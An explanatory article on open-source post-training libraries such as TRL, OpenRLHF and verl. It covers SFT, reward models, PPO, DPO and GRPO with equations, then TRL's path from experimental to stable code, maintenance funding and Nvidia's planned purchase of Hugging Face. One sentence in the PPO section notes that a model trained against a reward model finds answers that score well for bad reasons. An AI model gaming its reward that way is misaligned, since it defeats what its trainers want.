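# How open-source post-training libraries carry alignment methods from papers into practice

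## What is a post-training library, and what does it contain?

Post-training is all the training a language model goes through after pretraining, the phase in which it learns to predict text from a very large body of mostly web text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, keeps to a format, declines some requests and, in newer models, works through hard problems step by step. A post-training library is a software package that lets people outside the big laboratories do this. It contains ready-made code for published training methods and for running them on many graphics processors (GPUs) at once. Hugging Face's TRL, the community project OpenRLHF, NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner and ByteDance's verl are among the best known.

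*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who has worked on TRL, illustrates the effect of post-training by comparing how two models complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about state governors, a law on internet gambling and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, generates only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

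### Supervised fine-tuning and the reward model

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ an example answer made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, y_2, \dots$ The loss, which Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, give in a slightly different notation, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

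Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability it gives to the next token of the example answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. Training lowers the loss by making the example answers more probable. Pretraining uses the same loss on different data. SFT also normally leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to reply and not to write users' questions.

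SFT can train a model on good answers, but it cannot convey that one answer is better than another, or that a certain kind of answer is bad. Preference pairs supply that information. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, and a human or another model marks the better one. The chosen answer is $y_c$ and the rejected one is $y_r$.

A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any answer a single number. It is usually the SFT model with its last layer replaced by a small one that outputs a score $r_\psi(x, y)$, where $\psi$ stands for the reward model's weights. The scores connect to the pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, under which the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

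$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\psi(x, y_c) - r_\psi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\psi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x, y_c) - r_\psi(x, y_r)\big)$$

If both answers score the same, the model gives the human's choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probability or the loss, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

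### PPO and its four models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on the reward model. Left alone, such training goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people like and the language model will find answers that score well for bad reasons. The standard remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The objective is

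$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\psi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ that the model generates. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and the average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the reference model. OpenRLHF's example command for a 70-billion-parameter model starts $\beta$ at 0.01. At that value, an answer that is a hundred times more probable than under the reference model loses about 0.05 points of reward. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, used 0.003 in their demonstration run on Llama 3 70B.

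This formula states a goal and leaves open how to reach it. The first RLHF systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm. In its vocabulary the model in training is the policy. PPO works token by token and maximises

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

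Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written before that token, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the answer. The ratio $\rho_t$ measures how far training has already moved the token's probability, and the advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected. A positive advantage pushes the token's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The clip function keeps the ratio within $\varepsilon$ of 1, and Hu and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.2$ in their experiments. At that setting, the objective stops rewarding further increases once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 20% likelier. The same limit applies to decreases when the advantage is negative. Without clipping, several gradient steps on one batch of answers could wreck the model.

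PPO trains another model, called the value model or critic, to read a partial answer and predict the reward still to come. The advantage measures how much better the outcome was than this prediction. In its simplest form, it is the reward that followed, minus KL penalties, minus the prediction. Most libraries use a refinement called generalized advantage estimation, which combines prediction errors over several tokens.

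PPO-based RLHF thus involves four language models. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HybridFlow*, the paper behind verl, divide one PPO step into three stages:

1. **Generate.** The policy receives a batch of prompts and writes an answer to each, one token at a time.
2. **Score.** Each of the other models reads the finished answers once. The reward model returns a score, the reference model returns its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the value model returns its predictions. From these numbers the library computes an advantage for every token.
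3. **Update.** The policy takes one or more gradient steps on the clipped objective, and the value model takes steps that bring its predictions closer to the rewards that arrived.

The next step starts with fresh answers from the updated policy. The policy and the value model need the most memory because they are being trained, which requires storing gradients and the optimizer's running averages as well as weights. The reference and reward models need memory only for their weights.

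OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set this pattern, including the per-token KL penalty. According to Lambert, the recipe used around 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. For the models the paper calls InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed in gradients from pretraining text during PPO to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks. Many summaries leave this step out, and two implementations of "InstructGPT's PPO" can differ in whether they include it.

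Later methods are easiest to grasp by what they remove from this set-up.

| Model | Its job in PPO | What it starts from | Does PPO update it? | In DPO | In GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (actor) | Writes the answers; it is the model that users will get | SFT model | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | SFT model | No | Kept | Needed only if the KL penalty is on |
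| Reward model | Scores finished answers | SFT model, then preference pairs | No | Dropped | Needed only if no program can check the answer |
| Value model (critic) | Predicts the reward still to come | Reward model | Yes | Dropped | Dropped |

### DPO: preference pairs without the loop

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model, the value model and the generating of answers. It rests on a piece of algebra. The RLHF objective above has an exact solution, a policy $\pi^*$ that takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it up or down according to the reward:

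$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But one can solve the equation for the reward. Write $d_\pi(x, y)$ for the gap between the log-probabilities that a policy $\pi$ and the reference model give to an answer:

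$$d_\pi(x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The reward is then

$$r(x, y) = \beta\, \big(d_{\pi^*}(x, y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains, for each preference pair, is a loss that contains the policy and the reference model and nothing else:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\, \big[d_{\pi_\theta}(x, y_c) - d_{\pi_\theta}(x, y_r)\big]\Big)$$

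This is the reward-model loss, with the score replaced by the change in the policy's probability relative to the reference model. Training can run over a fixed file of preference pairs, much as SFT runs over a file of examples. The reference model does not need to stay in memory, because a library can compute its probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand and store them.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, reported results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF methods, including PPO, with almost no tuning. Lambert summarizes several later comparisons as showing a small advantage for reinforcement learning, and says DPO remains widely used because it is simple and because the data usually matter more than the algorithm. One common explanation for the gap is that the preference pairs come from other models or from earlier versions of the same model,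 so DPO never trains on what the model would write now. Another is that the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers in a pair, which can grow while the probabilities of both fall. It is unclear where the lost probability goes, and it may go to answers outside the dataset.

### RLOO, GRPO and rewards from a program

A cheaper way to get an expectation is to ask the model the same question several times. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) generates $K$ answers to a prompt and compares each with the average of the others. If answer $k$ has reward $r_k$, its advantage is

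$$A_k^{\text{RLOO}} = r_k - \frac{1}{K - 1} \sum_{i \neq k} r_i$$

*Back to Basics* (2024) proposed this for RLHF and argued that PPO was needlessly complicated for a model that starts out well trained. In its experiments, plain REINFORCE, the basic algorithm under RLOO, beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3% on every pairing of dataset and base model, and RLOO also beat both PPO and DPO. These comparisons come from the paper that proposed the method, and the DPO paper had also found its own method level with PPO or ahead of it.

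Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and keeps more of PPO. It samples a group of $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to one prompt, turns their rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and puts the result in PPO's clipped objective:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

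$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \Big( \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big)\right]$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for token $t$ of that answer. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas PPO uses its value model to compute a separate advantage for each token. GRPO also subtracts the KL penalty in the training objective, while PPO and RLOO subtract it from the reward.

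Suppose a model tries a problem four times, and one attempt is right and earns a reward of 1 while the other three earn 0. RLOO gives the right answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −0.33. GRPO subtracts the group mean, 0.25, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, which gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. The ratio between right and wrong is the same in both, because RLOO's advantage is also the distance from the group mean, multiplied by $K/(K-1)$ for $K$ attempts. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much weight different questions receive, with effects that depend on a library's default settings. If all four attempts earn the same reward, both methods give advantages of zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

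The rewards of 1 and 0 come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the reward is 1 if the checker finds the answer equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise. Lambert and his colleagues at Ai2 coined the name in their work on Tülu 3 in autumn 2024, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 made the technique famous. The Tülu 3 recipe ran RLVR on only about 10,000 prompts, after SFT on roughly a million examples and preference training on roughly a million pairs. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours for R1's reinforcement learning, about 5% of the GPU hours it used for the whole model.

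GRPO and RLVR often appear together, but neither requires the other. GRPO can also use rewards from a reward model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits its GRPO stage with bringing a general-purpose model closer to human preferences. The combination has become popular partly because it needs fewer models. GRPO removes the value model, and RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking program. Lambert notes that many reasoning recipes also switch off the KL penalty. They then need no reference model, only the language model being trained and the checking program.

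### What the code adds to the equation

In Lambert's textbook, the original DPO loss is four lines of Python, not counting two that only produce values for logging. Those four lines do arithmetic on probabilities that other code has already computed. A reward-model loss takes one line. Nearly all of a post-training library is the code around these losses, and Lambert says most of the difficulty is there, in preparing the data and spreading the work over many machines.

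Data formatting comes first. A conversation reaches the library as a list of system, user and assistant messages, but the model takes a single sequence of tokens. A chat template converts the list by inserting special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. Different model families use different markers. The library must also build the mask that sets which tokens count toward the loss. In a conversation with several turns, libraries commonly train on either every assistant message or only the last, and the SFT formula allows both.

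The largest open models do not fit on one GPU, so the library also splits the weights, gradients and data across many GPUs and keeps the parts synchronized. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate answers during training. Generating text one token at a time is a different kind of work from computing gradients, so libraries use a separate inference engine for it, such as vLLM, which is built to serve models quickly. After each update, the library must copy the new weights from the training engine to the inference engine.

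For example, OpenRLHF's command for PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model sets how many GPUs the policy, reference, reward and value models each get, how many copies of the inference engine to start, and how many GPUs each copy spans. It also sets which models share hardware, whether idle models move to CPU memory, and whether to apply the chat template and rescale the rewards. Only one of its options, the starting value of $\beta$, corresponds to a symbol in the RLHF objective.

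Hu and colleagues also list eleven techniques they used to keep their PPO implementation stable. Some settle details that the equations leave open, such as starting the value model from the reward model's weights, or training the value model alone for a while before updating the policy. Others are practical choices that don't follow from the PPO objective, such as giving the value model a higher learning rate. In one of their experiments, the learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the policy and $9 \times 10^{-6}$ for the value model, which is eighteen times higher.

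A library sets defaults for such values, which apply unless the user changes them. It also logs metrics during a run. For DPO, these typically include the loss, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, and the margin between chosen and rejected answers. For reinforcement learning, they include reward, answer length and KL divergence. These records are often the only early sign of trouble, because the loss can fall while the answers get worse.

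### The libraries

TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) is the oldest of the libraries in common use. Its first commit dates from before the spring of 2020, and it now belongs to Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly available models. It began as research code for reinforcement learning on language models and grew into a general collection of post-training methods. *TRL v1.0*, Hugging Face's release announcement of 31 March 2026, reports more than 75 methods, with SFT, DPO, reward modelling, RLOO and GRPO in the part that Hugging Face promises to keep stable.

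CarperAI, an open research group, published trlX shortly before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and a paper on it followed in 2023. Also in 2023, Microsoft published DeepSpeed-Chat, which runs the RLHF pipeline on DeepSpeed, Microsoft's software for distributed training. Both toolkits date from a time when RLHF was done with PPO, and their designs assume the four models described above.

Three libraries for larger models followed in 2024, including OpenRLHF and NeMo-Aligner. OpenRLHF, whose team included engineers at ByteDance, Tencent, NetEase and Alibaba, aimed to make PPO practical beyond 70 billion parameters. It placed PPO's four models on separate GPUs and stayed compatible with Hugging Face's model formats. In their paper, the team criticised TRL for merging the policy and value models to save memory, since a merged value model cannot start from the reward model's weights. NVIDIA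 built NeMo-Aligner to scale up to a thousand GPUs and to models such as Llama 3.1 405B, and it supported DPO and two other preference methods alongside PPO. NVIDIA has since replaced it with NeMo RL, which centres on reinforcement learning.

ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong built the third, verl, to make the reinforcement-learning loop easy to rearrange, so that researchers could write new algorithms without rewriting the underlying distributed code. The timing was good, because R1 appeared a few months later and prompted a wave of GRPO variants. The package page of verl 0.9.1, with news up to August 2026, lists PPO, GRPO, RLOO and several newer relatives. According to the same page, verl was used to train ByteDance's own Seed-Thinking-v1.5. The project moved from ByteDance's code repository to its own in January 2026. Preference training is a minor part of verl. Hugging Face's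 comparison of March 2026 marks it as having none, though verl's page mentions a recipe for self-play preference optimization, a relative of DPO.

Open Instruct is the codebase that Ai2, a non-profit laboratory, uses to post-train its own Tülu and OLMo models. Ai2 published it so that others can repeat the work. It covers SFT, preference training and RLVR because the Tülu 3 recipe uses all three.

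The newest group focuses mainly on reinforcement learning. PRIME-RL, from the company Prime Intellect, trains while answers are still being generated and connects to the company's hub of training environments. PipelineRL also overlaps generation and training, to increase throughput. OAT is a smaller research codebase for methods that learn from newly generated answers. With Tinker, a managed service from Thinking Machines Lab, the user writes the training loop and the company runs the GPUs. Outside this group, LLaMA-Factory and PyTorch's torchtune mainly serve people who want to fine-tune a model with a single script.

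Hugging Face's comparison of TRL with eight of these libraries reports 3.0 million downloads of TRL in a month, against 101,600 for verl and 3,600 for OpenRLHF. But verl had 20,200 GitHub stars, which developers give to projects they like, and TRL had 17,800. The two measures differ so much that neither works well as a count of users. Downloads include automatic installations by other software, and they may miss teams that install verl from source to run it on a cluster. Hugging Face makes TRL, and its comparison, like earlier ones by OpenRLHF's and verl's makers, favours the qualities its own library was built for.

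The comparison leaves out Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular fine-tuning tools with thousands of users between them, because they call TRL's trainers underneath. Someone who trains a model with Axolotl may never use TRL directly, but much of the training code that runs is TRL's. Hugging Face says that when TRL renamed an argument or changed a default, the change reached these tools' users at once. The comparison doesn't apply this distinction strictly, since LLaMA-Factory has its own column in the table even though its entries show that its DPO and PPO also run through TRL.

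## How does a method get from a paper into a library, and who keeps it working?

A paper on a new post-training method gives an equation and some results. Sometimes it comes with research code, which tends to fit one model family, one data format and one computing cluster. Before other people can use the method, someone has to rewrite it for a library, and someone then has to keep that version working as models and other software change. TRL is a good example to follow because Hugging Face has published the rules it applies.

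### The route into TRL

*Experimental*, a page in the documentation for Hugging Face's TRL library, describes four steps for adding a method. A developer first builds a prototype in a separate repository or a personal copy of TRL. When the prototype is ready for early users, it moves into `trl.experimental`, a directory inside the ordinary package. The developer then adds tests, a short documentation page and an example. Finally, if the interface has settled and people clearly want the method, it moves into the stable part of the library. Hugging Face includes unfinished methods in the package so that users can try them and report problems, which they wouldn't otherwise get to do because installing the package doesn't give them the development branches.

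Many contributions are much smaller than a new trainer. TRL's GKDTrainer implements generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), a way of training a small "student" model to match a larger "teacher". The GKD paper compared the method with an older baseline, in which the student imitates answers that the teacher wrote. A contributor with the username mst272 added that baseline to the trainer as a single on/off option, according to the release notes reproduced in *Trl* by Safety, a company that checks Python packages for vulnerabilities.

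None of the four steps requires anyone to reproduce the paper's results. Tests can catch crashes and unexpected changes in output, but a trainer can pass them and still train worse models than the paper reported. The code is connected to the research mostly through documentation. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* links each trainer to the papers it implements, so users can at least compare the two.

New models then require further changes. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so a reward function that checks the whole output can score their answers incorrectly. Although the equation for GRPO is the same in both cases, TRL now has one function for checking ordinary answers and another for reasoning models, and the user has to pick the right one.

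### Stable and experimental code

Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, Hugging Face has applied different rules to the stable and experimental parts of TRL. The stable part follows semantic versioning, so a change that breaks existing users' code has to wait for a new major version, in this case 2.0. In the experimental part, any release may change or remove a method without warning, and the maintainers may leave a method's bugs unfixed until it moves to the stable part. TRL displays a notice when a user loads experimental code, and the user can turn the notice off.

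Hugging Face adopted this arrangement because new methods appear faster than anyone can tell which will last. If TRL accepted only mature methods, it would fall behind within months, but if Hugging Face promised to keep every method stable, it would have to break that promise whenever one turned out badly.

Methods have also moved from the stable part of TRL to the experimental part, even after a long time in the library. GKDTrainer was in TRL by version 0.16, well before Hugging Face created the experimental directory, which it did no later than November 2025. At its creation, the directory's list of contents read "Nothing here yet". Hugging Face's *Generalized Knowledge Distillation Trainer*, the documentation for version 1.7.0, lists GKDTrainer under `trl.experimental`, so Hugging Face must have moved it there from the main package.

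Hugging Face decides whether to promote a method by weighing the work of maintaining it against how much people use it. A method can pass because many people use it, or because its code is so close to that of an existing stable method that it takes little work to maintain. Hugging Face gives no threshold, so the decision rests on the maintainers' judgement. In March 2026, Hugging Face named KTO and several distillation methods as the next candidates. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable, so it needs no preference pairs. By version 1.11, in August, users could import it directly from the main package.

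This test is sensible for a team with limited time, but it doesn't measure whether a method trains better models. Use depends partly on the library itself, because cautious users will avoid a method labelled experimental, and the resulting low use counts against promoting it. A specialised safety method that a few laboratories need badly would do poorly on this test unless its code were easy to maintain.

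### Duplicated code and the Judge that nobody used

In Hugging Face's TRL library, DPO and KTO have separate trainers, each with its own code for preparing data, even where the two overlap. Programmers usually try to avoid such duplication, and both methods train on a fixed file of answers. Hugging Face nevertheless rejected the obvious design, a general "offline trainer" containing the shared code, with a small addition for each method.

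Keeping a separate trainer for each method helps because researchers keep changing what the methods have in common. The reward model is central to PPO, but later methods such as DPO don't need one, so a library built around it would have needed rebuilding. With separate trainers, a developer can change DPO without first working out how the change affects KTO.

A bug in duplicated code has to be fixed in every copy. Hugging Face tries to keep this manageable by making related trainers as similar as possible. RLOO and GRPO differ mainly in how they turn rewards into advantages, and large parts of their code in its library match almost line for line, so a fix to one usually carries over easily to the other. This also makes RLOO easier to maintain, which helps it qualify as stable.

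Researchers evaluate model answers in many ways, for example by asking a stronger model which of two answers is better. Early on, Hugging Face wrote a common interface for these methods in TRL, called Judge. Hugging Face says hardly anyone used it, because it didn't match how people ran evaluations and put an extra layer between the user and the code that did the work. Judge was still in the repository in March 2026, mostly as a leftover. Hugging Face now thinks it should have published the individual evaluators without the shared interface.

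### One promotion, from first commit to stable

The distillation trainer shows how the rules work in practice. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* introduced GKD in June 2023 to address the mismatch between the fixed answers a student model trains on and the text it later generates itself. In GKD, the student generates answers during training, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each possible next token.

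Hugging Face already had GKDTrainer for on-policy distillation, but in spring 2026 it added a second implementation. The commit, *Add DistillationTrainer for efficient on-policy distillation*, changed seven files, added 2,873 lines and put the new trainer in the experimental directory. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models* demonstrates the trainer with an example in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model teaches a related 4-billion-parameter model to solve school mathematics problems. The teacher runs on a separate server, so it doesn't have to share the student's GPUs.

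The trainer compares the two models at every token position. Let $p$ be the teacher's probabilities for the next token, $q$ the student's, and $m$ the average of the two. The loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

The divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions is zero when they agree exactly and can't exceed about 0.69. If only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.10. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer produces 150 million probabilities for each model, so the trainer computes the loss in chunks to save memory.

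Hugging Face's *Distillation Trainer*, the documentation for version 1.6.0 of June 2026, still lists the trainer as experimental. The `lmbda` setting controls how much of the training uses the student's own answers, and `beta` shifts the weight between the two halves of the loss. The formula above corresponds to a `beta` of 0.5. By August the trainer was stable, according to Hugging Face's *TRL*, the package page for version 1.11.0. It became stable four or five months after its first commit.

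The older GKDTrainer was still experimental in August, although Hugging Face had mentioned it in March as a possible candidate for promotion. Judging by the promotion test, this is probably because the new trainer does the same job and can work with much larger teachers, so a second stable trainer for the same purpose would be hard to justify. The method thus became stable a little over three years after its paper, in its second implementation.

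Work continued after promotion. In September Hugging Face's *Async Distillation* described a further version, in which the student keeps generating answers during training. This version needs recent releases of both vLLM, the inference engine, and Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code. The two packages had conflicting requirements at the time, so users had to install vLLM first and then force Transformers in without its usual dependencies. TRL's maintainers had to deal with both the conflict and the workaround, though neither has anything to do with distillation.

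### How a change in TRL reaches other tools

Unsloth and Axolotl call TRL's trainers, so their users depend on TRL decisions they may never hear about. When an Axolotl user starts a DPO run, Axolotl reads the configuration file, creates a TRL trainer and passes it the settings. If TRL has renamed one of those settings, the program stops with an error. If TRL has changed the default for a setting that Axolotl leaves unset, training runs without an error but produces a somewhat different model.

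A tool can protect its users by requiring a particular TRL version or by setting every important value itself, but both take work. TRL released 17 versions from 1.0.0 to 1.12.0 and had reached 1.14 by 10 September 2026, with a new minor version about every twelve days. A tool that stays on an old version misses later fixes and support for new models.

Some changes to defaults are harmless. At one point TRL made "text" the default name for the dataset column that holds the training text, because many users already called it that. Users whose column had that name could delete a line of configuration, and tools that passed their own column name were unaffected. A new default learning rate would matter much more. Semantic versioning doesn't settle whether such a default is part of the interface that maintainers have promised to keep.

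The promise also doesn't cover every method that other libraries get from TRL. In March 2026 LLaMA-Factory offered DPO, KTO and ORPO, another preference method, through TRL. Hugging Face classed ORPO as experimental, so it could change or remove the code in any release. LLaMA-Factory's users would have seen ORPO listed beside DPO. Dependence can also run the other way, since TRL uses Unsloth's optimized code to speed up some training.

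### Downloads, stars and trained models

In Hugging Face's March 2026 figures, downloads and stars are also mismatched for libraries other than TRL and verl. The last column of this table divides monthly downloads by GitHub stars.

| Library | Downloads a month | GitHub stars | Time since last release | Downloads per star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 | Released that day | 169 |
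| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 | 11 months | 65 |
| Tinker | 363,300 | 3,000 | No release | 121 |
| verl | 101,600 | 20,200 | 1 week | 5 |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 | 3 months | 0.4 |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | 1 day | 0.4 |

Each download is one copy of the package fetched from PyPI, the public index of Python software. A company whose servers reinstall everything for each job can generate thousands of downloads without adding a user, whereas each GitHub account can star a project only once. LLaMA-Factory has nearly four times as many stars as TRL but under a hundredth of its downloads, perhaps because many of its users copy the repository and run it directly.

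People can keep downloading a library long after its developers stop adding features. Torchtune's developers had stopped by August 2025, but the package still had 370,900 downloads a month in March 2026. Hugging Face's comparison listed GRPO as "in development" for torchtune that March, months after the team had ruled out new features.

Neither measure counts trained models. One installation may run hundreds of experiments or none, and a team that trains a model for millions of people may download the library once. Hugging Face acknowledges that most uses of TRL are private and hard to measure, but still takes the figures as a sign that TRL works on "a distinctly different scale". That is fair for installations, but in the same comparison verl, rather than TRL, is credited with tests on a 671-billion-parameter model, and a single run of that size may matter more than thousands of small ones.

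### Who pays for the upkeep

Hundreds of people have contributed to TRL, including outsiders, according to Hugging Face, but the company does much of the steady work. Quentin Gallouédec, one of the main developers, is listed on his Hugging Face profile as a member of the company's organization. Open-source projects need people like him because new issues keep arriving. Ecosyste.ms, which catalogues open-source projects, recorded 540 open issues for TRL in about August 2025.

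Hugging Face has commercial reasons to pay for TRL's maintenance. TRL's examples load models and datasets from the company's site, and some of its newer features run on computers the company rents out, so Hugging Face benefits even if TRL makes no money itself. Other sponsors had their own reasons, and three libraries are examples of what can happen when those reasons weaken.

Castricato (2023), who had led the team at CarperAI before moving to EleutherAI, another research group, explained that the team built trlX because PPO was hard to implement and to scale to large models. Ecosyste.ms shows that the last release, version 0.7.0, added PPO and SFT on NVIDIA's NeMo software, shortly before simpler methods drew people away from PPO. The last change to the repository dates from 8 January 2024. When Ecosyste.ms checked in March 2025, the repository had 4,592 stars and had not been archived.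 In July 2026, Good First Issue's *Repository Issues*, on a site that finds beginners' tasks in open-source projects, still listed a trlX request from February 2023 as suitable for newcomers, though anyone who took it up would probably have waited a long time for a reply.

**NeMo-Aligner.** NVIDIA shut this library down more clearly. It ended active maintenance on 15 May 2025, a year after Shen and colleagues' paper, according to a notice on the repository that directs users to NeMo RL. NVIDIA archived the repository on 19 November 2025, which made it read-only. NVIDIA had trained Nemotron-4-340B Instruct with NeMo-Aligner, but the library depended on the older NeMo framework, which NVIDIA was splitting into separate libraries. NVIDIA promoted NeMo RL partly because it made models in Hugging Face's format easier to use. The NeMo-Aligner repository had 122 open issues when Ecosyste.ms recorded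 it. People who had built on NeMo-Aligner had to move their own code to the successor.

PyTorch's developers started torchtune in late 2023, and it drew more than 150 contributors. By August 2025, ebsmothers had announced the project's end in *The future of torchtune*, a notice signed by seven members of the team. The team stopped new development immediately, promised critical fixes during 2025, and said they were building a replacement in a new repository that would focus more on scale, agents and reinforcement learning.

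Torchtune casts some doubt on the view that TRL survives because of its design. In an early note on torchtune, PyTorch developers said that they too had chosen to avoid abstractions and accept duplicated code to keep the library readable. Their code may well have been easy to change, but a company decides where its engineers spend their time. Meta (2025), which employs much of the PyTorch team, said that it planned in half-year periods and weighed the needs of its own users together with those of the wider community. Good design can make a library easier to maintain, but its sponsor still has to want to support it.

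### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which sponsors TRL, may soon have a new owner. In September 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement to buy the company for 12.93 billion dollars. Nvidia had joined Hugging Face's 2023 funding round, and Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned down a further 500 million dollars from Nvidia in 2025 to stay independent.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, and US Justice Department officials have asked whether it would give the chip maker control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, which relies on two unnamed people. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may not lead to any action.

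So far there is no visible effect on TRL. About a week after the announcement, Dirhoussi (2026), with Gallouédec and two other Hugging Face developers, presented new features of TRL 1.14 in *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs*. These features let users train a small add-on to a model, a few megabytes in size, on one machine and send it to other machines that generate the answers. The work continues the asynchronous GRPO plan that Hugging Face set out in March.

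Nvidia has pledged to keep Hugging Face open to every model builder, cloud and type of chip, and not to require Nvidia hardware. The announcement doesn't mention TRL, which overlaps with Nvidia's own NeMo RL. Nvidia lists NeMo RL for SFT, DPO and GRPO, which make up much of TRL's stable part, on anything from one GPU to more than a thousand. Nvidia could keep both, with TRL for people who want something simple and NeMo RL for large clusters, or it could decide that one team is enough.

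The terms give some reason to expect continuity. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* reports that they include up to about a billion dollars in shares to retain employees who join Nvidia, though this doesn't tie anyone to TRL in particular. If Nvidia lost interest, TRL's Apache licence would also let others copy the code and carry on, but they would need to find the people and money to do it. trlX has an equally permissive licence, but its repository has not changed since January 2024.

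## Why is a correct implementation harder than the equation suggests?

The equations for reward models and PPO leave many decisions to the programmer, such as how to mark the end of an answer and which token's score to use as the reward. A wrong choice rarely stops the run, so the fault may show up only later, for example in a model that rambles.

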